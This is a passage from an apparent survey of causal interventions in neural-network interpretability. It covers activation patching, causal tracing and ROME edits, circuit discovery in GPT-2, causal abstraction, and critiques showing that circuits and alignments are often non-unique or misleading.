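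Zero and mean replacements find more of the components that a task depends on, but some of these have little to do with the task itself. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it might lower the probability of the correct verb in sentences about dogs, but would not explain how the model makes verbs agree with nouns in general. Matched inputs give more specific results, but researchers have to construct them carefully and will miss components that do not respond to the chosen contrast.

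### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes about occupations. After "The nurse said that", the model they tested gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Their metric was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse".

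Vig et al. (2020) measured the effects of neurons on gender bias using 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 occupations. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 Small, intervening on only 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as intervening on all of them, and about 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all neurons. The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers, while the neurons with the largest effects were in the first layer and in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. On the occupation prompts, the total effect was about 112 in the trained model and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training.

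*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer version of the study, compares the effect of intervening on all heads together with the sum of the heads' separate effects. The two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total. Nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear system, and Vig and colleagues call it surprising. Ten heads matched the effect of all 144, but many heads reduced the effect, so some of the other 134 may have cancelled each other out rather than done nothing.

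Using "man" as the counterfactual limits what the neuron results show about stereotypes. A neuron that only encodes that a man is male could have a large indirect effect when a researcher copies its value from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt. This would show that the neuron can change the predicted pronoun, but not that its usual value on "nurse" produces the stereotyped prediction. A researcher could test the latter by replacing the neuron's value on "nurse" with its value on an occupation with no strong gender association.

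### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to ask where a language model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, restores values and needs three runs. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third run they keep the noise but set one hidden state to its clean value. If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

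total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one state restored) − P(corrupted).

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. This site was a new finding. Restoring late hidden states at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected so close to the prediction. At the earlier site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

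Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring hidden states at the same token contain much of the same information and their effects overlap. The ratio 8.7/18.6, or 47%, is therefore not the fraction of a fact that layer 15 contains.

To find out what the MLPs contribute, Meng and colleagues restored each hidden state again while holding the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring one in higher layers still had an effect. The effect of the earlier states must therefore depend on the MLPs in the middle layers. Holding attention at its corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. They proposed that these MLPs retrieve facts when the model processes the last token of a subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt.

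They tested this by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that turns a key *k*, which represents the subject, into a value *v*, which represents what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact with key *k*\* and value *v*\*, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ.

Here C records how keys usually vary, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the error *v*\* − W*k*\*. The formula makes Ŵ*k*\* equal *v*\* while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 test cases, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues took their editing results to confirm that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

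### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing effects barely predicted how well edits worked in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. They took 652 facts the model knew and used ROME to insert a false answer for each at several layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

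ROME's high success rate may partly explain this result. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for most of that variation. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing effects never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They added the most in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name.

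Researchers use causal tracing and editing to answer different causal questions. In tracing, they keep the weights fixed and identify which activations carry enough information to recover the original answer from a corrupted input. In editing, they look for weights they could change to produce a different answer. An edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply, so it may succeed far from where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any MLP in the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

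The finding weakens a common way of confirming tracing results, though it does not make those results wrong. In many studies, researchers identify a component, change it, and treat the resulting change in behaviour as proof that they found the right one. If the same edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence about where the fact is stored. Researchers also need to try the edit in places where their method did not find the fact.

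### A circuit for choosing a name

Causal tracing scores each component separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 Small uses many components together to perform indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets about 80% of such prompts right.

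Wang and colleagues used several kinds of intervention to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong answer, "John", the subject of the second clause.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model when researchers replace everything outside it with average values. This one kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A circuit is complete if removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model has similar effects on both. It is minimal if every head in it affects its performance, at least when certain other heads are missing. They concluded that the results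 supported their explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

The criteria for completeness and minimality involve removing groups of heads because a model can compensate for the loss of one. Disabling the name-mover heads caused other heads to take over part of their function. A test that removes heads one at a time would therefore underestimate what the name-movers normally contribute and could miss these backup heads altogether.

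### Testing what a component computes

Patching shows that a component affects the output, but a researcher may also want to know what the component computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher proposes a simple model, assigns a group of network units to each of its variables, and gives a rule for translating the units' activations into that variable's value. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the units has the same result, once translated, as making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

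In the Stanford example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a group of units, L, holds the sum of the first two. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a base input, here 1, 3, 5, while giving L the state it has on a source input. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should output the sum of the source input's first two numbers and 5. Other hypotheses about L predict different outputs.

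| What L holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 2, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 | 9 |
| The first number | 12 | 10 |
| The third number | 10 | 13 |
| The sum of the first two | 14 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| All three numbers | 15 | 16 |

Two hypotheses both predict an output of 12 with the source 4, 5, 6, but they predict different outputs with the source 2, 5, 9. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly on this measure. A network that added the last two numbers first would be an example.

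Interchange interventions cannot show whether L holds the sum or the two numbers separately, because copying either would change the output in the same way. Both encodings fit the theory because it describes L's role in the computation, and its translation rule can assign the same value to every pair of numbers with the same sum.

Geiger and colleagues show that mediation analysis is a special case in which the simple model has only an input, a mediator and an output. Ordinary patching usually tests whether the output changes, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether it changes to the value that a stated algorithm predicts. This makes a wrong hypothesis easier to reject.

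The theory also covers quantities spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1 on the base input and 5 and 5 on the source input, and the network uses their sum. Copying either neuron alone would give the wrong sum. A researcher can instead describe the pair by its sum and difference, replace the base sum of 4 with the source sum of 10, and keep the base difference of 2. Converting back gives activations of 6 and 4. In real networks nobody knows in advance which combination to use, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one that makes the interchange interventions succeed.

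### Choosing a mediator

The studies so far intervened on neurons, attention heads, MLPs and hidden states, and their conclusions depend partly on which of these they chose. In the 2026 edition of their survey, Mueller and colleagues compare the options. Testing a whole layer is easy but reveals little, because all information from the input passes through it. Copying every activation in a layer from another input gives the same output as running the network on that input.

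Researchers can test neurons and heads one at a time, but a network with N of them has 2ᴺ possible groups, far too many to try. Individual neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore uses directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A direction often matches a recognisable concept better than any neuron does, but there are infinitely many directions, so researchers need another trained model to find useful ones. A common choice is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of features and reconstructs each list of activations from a few of them. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the features only describe patterns in the activations, so researchers must intervene on them to test whether they affect the network's output.

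Mueller and colleagues recommend different mediators for different goals. They suggest sparse features for researchers who have no hypothesis yet, and alignment search for those who want to test one. Neurons, heads or layers may be enough for finding a place to edit. The evidence for these recommendations is still limited. One study they cite removed bias more effectively by disabling sparse features than by disabling neurons, but another found that directions learned from labelled examples worked much better than sparse autoencoders.

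A reasonable hypothesis can lead researchers to the wrong variable. One group looked for a representation of black and white pieces in a network trained on the board game Othello. Later researchers found that the network represents the pieces as "mine" and "my opponent's", so its representation of a black piece changes every turn. Researchers can use interventions to test a proposed variable, but a failed test does not show them which variable would be better.

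### Attribution graphs

Exact patching requires a separate run for each component, which becomes expensive in large models. A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from a small, fixed number of passes through the network. If *h* is an activation, *h*′ its value on the counterfactual input and *m* the output metric, the estimated effect is

(∂*m*/∂*h*) × (*h*′ − *h*).

The derivative is the slope of the metric at the current activation, so the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same all the way to *h*′. The slope for a component may be near zero even if changing its activation a lot has a large effect. Mueller and colleagues call such estimates "technically not causal", since nobody has changed the component.

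In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use linear estimates of this kind to map the steps a model takes on a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with sparse features, and fixed the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the graph shows the strongest influences.

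In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that promote the answer "Austin". Because the graph described the substitute, and the original model might have worked differently, the researchers then intervened on the original. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model first identifies the state and then uses it to find the capital, but it does not confirm every other connection in the graph. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

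### Training a network to have the right mediators

Researchers can also train a network so that chosen variables mediate its behaviour. In interchange intervention training, which the Stanford AI Lab described in 2022, the network learns both to answer ordinary inputs correctly and to give the output that a simple causal model predicts after an interchange intervention. The adding network, for example, would learn to answer 14 when L receives the sum 9 from another input.

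Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) turned mediation analysis into a training objective in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Their system, CCW-Net, takes the internal representation of a trained network, converts it into a set of named concepts, and computes its output from those concepts alone. In one task, an aircraft follows another, and the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive, two of which apply at any moment. Training penalises the system if changing the representation of an absent concept alters the output, if the present concepts do not produce the correct output by themselves, or if the concepts' separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. The last penalty pushes the network towards a structure in which an effect can be divided unambiguously among mediators.

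Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the output passed through the concepts that were present. On the aircraft task the share was 94.5%, compared with 50.0% for an earlier system that predicted the concepts almost as accurately. Half is the expected share if the effect is spread evenly over all four concepts, so accurately predicted concepts can be a poor guide to what determines the output.

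Most of the improvement came from the new architecture. Without the penalties, CCW-Net still reached 88.1% on the aircraft task. On a driving task, it reached 89.8% with the penalties and 87.5% without them, a difference well within the uncertainty over ten seeds. On a bird classification task, which was run only without the penalties, it reached 91.3%, compared with 41.6% for a standard concept-based model. The results also depended on good labels. In separate aircraft experiments, mislabelling 10% of the data lowered the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of the predicted concepts barely changed.

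These percentages describe CCW-Net, not the network it was built on. CCW-Net learns to imitate the original network's behaviour, and its error in the driving task was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept-based system. The original network may reach its decisions without using the named concepts. Replacing it with CCW-Net gives engineers a system whose outputs depend mostly on those concepts, but explaining the original still requires intervening on it directly.

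## What internal interventions leave undetermined

A researcher who patches a trained network can measure a component's effect exactly for a given input, replacement value and output metric. Calling the component *the* mechanism of a behaviour is a stronger claim, because it rules out other mechanisms that would produce the same measurements. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues point out that the indirect effect is identifiable because the researcher has fully specified the model and the intervention, but that the mechanism's location is not identifiable.

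### Several circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the usual criteria for a good explanation leave only one candidate. The experiments used networks small enough for a computer to check a very large number of candidates. The main network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs, A and B, is 1.

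Several algorithms can build XOR from simpler logical operations. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs true if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs true if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output, even though they compute different intermediate values. When A and B are both true, for example, "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, while "A but not B" and "B but not A" are both false. Explaining how the network computes XOR requires knowing which of these intermediate values it uses.

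Many researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by running every possible sub-network on its own. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, meaning ways to assign every neuron a logical operation that fits its activations.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its variables. Méloux and colleagues did this for two algorithms, searching for groups of neurons where interchange interventions always had the predicted result. They found 159 such alignments between variables and neurons, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

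The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 by the circuit-first method and 8 by the algorithm-first method. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. In a larger network that distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

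These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. The test for circuits was also lenient, since a sub-network passed if it gave the right answers by itself. Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit for completeness, and a similar check might exclude many of the 85. Two binary inputs also provide only four cases, which leaves few ways to tell hypotheses apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But the perfect alignments with two different algorithms are a real conflict, and preferring the simplest explanation did not resolve it.

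One response is that a unique explanation is unnecessary, because an engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that allows this. Méloux and colleagues accept this position as long as researchers say what their explanation is for. However, explanations that agree on every tested input may make different predictions about new inputs. Nobody has shown that explanations are non-unique to the same degree in large language models, since nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects non-uniqueness to disappear in larger models should show why.

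### Maps that fit any algorithm

The rule that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables can be linear, like the sum and difference of two neurons, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows complicated nonlinear rules, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such rule is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. A perfect alignment therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses.

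The most important assumptions are that every input produces a different pattern of activations in each layer, and that each layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, the translation rule can then act as a lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself, leaving the network only to produce the output. The rule can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after an intervention, and convert the result into a pattern that makes the network produce that output.

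The proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a rule from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, using the task of identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order in which the two names appeared and reappeared. With a flexible nonlinear rule, interchange intervention accuracy on new test cases reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the version with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible rule was almost perfectly accurate at every checkpoint. On another task, however, flexible rules stayed at about 50% accuracy for one of three algorithms, probably because they were still not flexible enough.

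Sutter and colleagues agree that restricting the rules to linear ones avoids the problem. In the same Pythia model, linear rules reached near-perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that a linear alignment depends on something the model has learned.

Using only linear rules is justified only if networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear rules found an algorithm's variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while nonlinear rules found them in every layer. The third layer may encode the variables nonlinearly, or the nonlinear rules may have computed the variables themselves, and the accuracy scores do not distinguish these possibilities. Researchers who used probes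 had the same difficulty, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network does not represent in any useful form. They proposed several ways of penalising complicated probes but never agreed on one.

Philosophers have a related argument that almost any physical system implements almost any computation, if one can freely choose how to describe the system's states. Many assumed that requiring the description to also get causes and counterfactuals right would block this argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger version, since it applies to descriptions that meet such a requirement.

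### Patching through a dormant path

Linear rules can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change a network's output through a path the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units have activations h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = *x*, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the number to the output. h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies. Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and copies in values from a run on input 5, which gives (5, 0, 5).

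| What the researcher copies | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The sum h₁ + h₂, keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the sum has the same effect as copying h₃, even though copying both units in full has no effect. The sum changes because h₁ changes. To match the new sum without changing the difference, the patch must also raise h₂, which affects the output.

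Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and name-mover heads in later layers use it to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for this signal in the hidden state after layer 8, through which it has to pass, and in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes almost nothing to the task. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. At 100% the preference is gone, above 100% it is reversed, and below zero it is stronger than before.

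| Patch | In the MLP | In the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden state, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the model by itself, and copying all the MLP's activations did not reproduce the effect. At least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP's internal activations have no influence on its output, so an MLP can contain many such directions. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so that direction did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

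Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing did not locate them. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME edits are nearly equivalent to a closely related change along a single direction. Such an edit can work by opening a dormant path in a layer that does not store the fact, which helps to explain Hase and colleagues' result.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that a network's activations normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation can have a disconnected part. Their example applies the test to h₃ in the copying network. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores makes the patched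 output 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject the only unit that carries the number.

This example depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the shortened direction to length one, the length for which Makelov and colleagues define patching. With rescaling, the output is 5. It is also 5 for the misleading sum of h₁ and h₂, because removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in both cases. The copying network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

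Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Patching the MLP direction switched the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, although the unpatched model was right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search failed to find anything in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes almost half of the model's preference for the correct name, even if the answer rarely changes. Wu and colleagues counter that a preference can shrink by half without changing the model's behaviour, for instance if the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%.

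When Wu and colleagues repeated Makelov and colleagues' experiment, they got about 4% accuracy in the MLP and 70% in the hidden state, close to the original results. Neither group thinks that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP direction to choose a name, but they disagree about whether a dormant path is a false finding or a true but unexpected fact about the network. Researchers explaining the network's ordinary behaviour should treat it as a false finding, but those studying how the network could be made to behave may want to find such paths. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in hidden states and checking any learned direction with further experiments.

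### Backup components

Dormant paths can also make an important component look unimportant, as with the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar behaviour in large language models and called it the hydra effect. Méloux and colleagues describe the effect as one where removing a component may not change the model's behaviour, even when other evidence suggests the component is important, because another path produces the same result.

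Suppose attention head A adds 3 to a model's preference for the correct name, and a later head, B, adds nothing. If a researcher removes A, B starts to add 2, so the preference falls by only 1. If the researcher removes A and also holds B at its usual value, the preference falls by 3. Both results are correct. An engineer who plans to delete A needs the first, while someone who wants to know what A normally contributes needs the second. Removing B alone has no effect, so it doesn't reveal that B is a backup for A.

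In the OR system, both components are always active and each is enough by itself. Here, B becomes active only when A is missing, so recordings of the normal network would not reveal its role.

Redundancy also increases the number of valid circuits. If either of two paths is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit that contains either path alone can be perfectly faithful. Méloux and colleagues suggest describing networks at a coarser level, where a single variable could stand for both paths. This would lose detail, but researchers would not have to choose between the paths.

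### Activations that no input produces

In the copying network, every input gives activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Patching the sum of h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and copying h₃, which does carry the number, gives (1, 0, 5). No input could produce either combination, so an unnatural combination of activations is not enough to dismiss a result. The two cases still differ, because h₃ is 5 on some inputs but h₂ is never 2.

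Makelov and colleagues looked for a similar change in GPT-2 Small. They measured the MLP's output along the direction that most affects the name-mover heads' attention. Without a patch, this output differed only slightly between sentences with the two name orders. The patch made the difference large and reversed its direction, so the later heads received a signal that the MLP does not normally produce.

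Researchers can detect such cases by comparing each patched value with its range on ordinary inputs. Values that are ordinary individually but never occur together are harder to detect. Copying a complete hidden state does not fully solve this, because the hidden states of the other tokens still come from a different input. The experiment correctly shows how later layers respond to an unfamiliar combination, but the network may never respond that way in use.

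### How much circuits vary

Researchers also have to estimate a circuit from a limited number of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the result depends on the prompts and on the method. The authors first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects by attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

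Some of this variation is real, since a connection may matter for some prompts and not for others. But the variation still makes the average effect uncertain, and when a search keeps only the most important connections, a small change in the averages can produce a different circuit. To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit with each one. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights.

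Méloux and colleagues compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. The average was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799), though the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

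The choice of method could make a much larger difference. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with a year later than the one in the prompt. For one version of Llama, one set of choices produced a circuit of 28 connections and another produced a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful. They gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. One search replaced activations with averages and the other with values from matched inputs. These replacements measure different causal effects, so some disagreement is reasonable, but a reader who saw only one circuit would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

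The indirect object identification task gave an even lower index, 0.071. This is weaker evidence of rival explanations because neither circuit explained the model's behaviour well. Each had fewer than ten connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Researchers who corrupt inputs with random noise, as in causal tracing, must also choose how much noise to add. Méloux and colleagues varied the amount between 0.01 and 5 in GPT-2 Small and found that this changed which connections appeared important. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2.

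Unstable results do not prove that a circuit is unidentifiable. More prompts would reduce the instability that comes from sampling, but they would not distinguish between two circuits that fit every prompt equally well. The study's results are also mostly limited to attribution patching and its variants. The Jaccard index gives every connection the same weight, so circuits with a low index might still share a stable core of important connections.

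### Comparisons with random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation that works equally well for it cannot be about learning. In their paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with new random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1).

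A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues used 20 random copies in each experiment, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A single random copy that matched the trained network would raise it to 0.095.

In one experiment, probes on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, were trained on 1,000 sentences from film reviews to predict whether a review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of the model. In a second experiment, probes were trained to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a third, probes on a Pythia model predicted the location of a place from its name. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained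 model's word embeddings, and probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than probes on the copies.

Probes can do well on random networks because these networks still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. The first experiment shows that the probes' success was not good evidence that BERT has a representation of sentiment, though it may still have one. The third experiment shows that the choice of what to randomise matters, because copies that keep the trained embeddings also keep any geographic information they contain.

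None of these three experiments involved patching, but other studies have tested interventions on random networks or weights. The flexible alignments of Sutter and colleagues fail this comparison because they were perfect in random networks. The MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found also fails, because it worked with random MLP weights. The gender bias effect that Vig and colleagues measured passes, because it almost disappeared in a random network. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless call the comparison "a very low bar". Passing it shows that training contributed to a result, but two incompatible circuits in the same trained network could both pass.

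### Stating the assumptions

Researchers who set a mediator directly do not need to assume sequential ignorability, but they do need other assumptions, such as that their patches do not open dormant paths. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers on mechanistic interpretability should state these assumptions and usually do not. In their audit of 30 papers, none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 used a validation metric, such as faithfulness or alignment accuracy, to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. The count depends on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between their two coders.

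The audit is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. The coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a metric in their place. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated sections, but six papers discussed their assumptions in part. One person did all the coding, and the papers were not a random sample. Dedicated sections may well be rare, but the audits do not give a reliable estimate of how often papers substitute a metric for an argument.

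Lin and Liu propose five requirements for papers that make causal claims and illustrate them with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for identifying the indirect object. A fuller version of that example could look like this.

| Requirement | Application to the circuit |
|---|---|
| Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about association | The claim is causal: 26 attention heads produce most of the model's preference for the correct name |
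| Name the identification strategy | Replace the activations of chosen heads and measure the change in preference |
| List the assumptions, with reasons and evidence | *Completeness:* the circuit contains every important path. *Exclusivity:* the replacements do not open dormant paths. *Metric:* the difference in logits between the two names captures the behaviour |
| Test each main assumption, analyse its sensitivity, or say what would count against it | *Completeness:* remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compare the effects, as Wang and colleagues did. *Exclusivity:* try other replacement values and check that activations stay within their usual range. *Metric:* repeat the analysis with the probabilities of all words |
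| Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails | *Completeness:* the circuit may be only one of several that could produce the behaviour. *Exclusivity:* the heads can affect the answer but may not normally do so. *Metric:* the circuit explains the choice between two names but not why the model predicts a name at all |

Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk that such sections become boilerplate. For example, a list of assumptions would not have exposed the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP. Makelov and colleagues exposed it by patching the whole MLP and by removing the disconnected part of the direction. The fourth requirement calls for tests of this kind, but authors could also meet it by stating what would count against an assumption, without running any test.

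## Experiments that change the training run

Patching a finished network shows what its parts do, but not why training produced them. It can also mislead researchers about what the network needed in order to learn. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) describes how a feature could form early in training, stop being useful, and remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. To find out whether something matters for learning, researchers have to change it during training.

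### Forks, clamps and doses

These experiments compare training runs that differ in one respect. Researchers usually use the same random seeds for each run. They can also fork a run by continuing several copies of one checkpoint under different conditions. The copies share everything up to the fork, so any differences between them must come from later events, and comparing them cannot show the effect of anything that happened earlier.

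A researcher can change a training run once or keep making the change. After a one-off change, such as shrinking all the weights at step 1,000, training continues as usual and may soon undo it. A clamp makes a correction after every step to hold a quantity, such as the weight norm, at a chosen value. This interferes with training much more, and the repeated correction might itself disturb learning. A clamp experiment therefore needs a control run in which the same kind of correction holds the quantity near its usual value.

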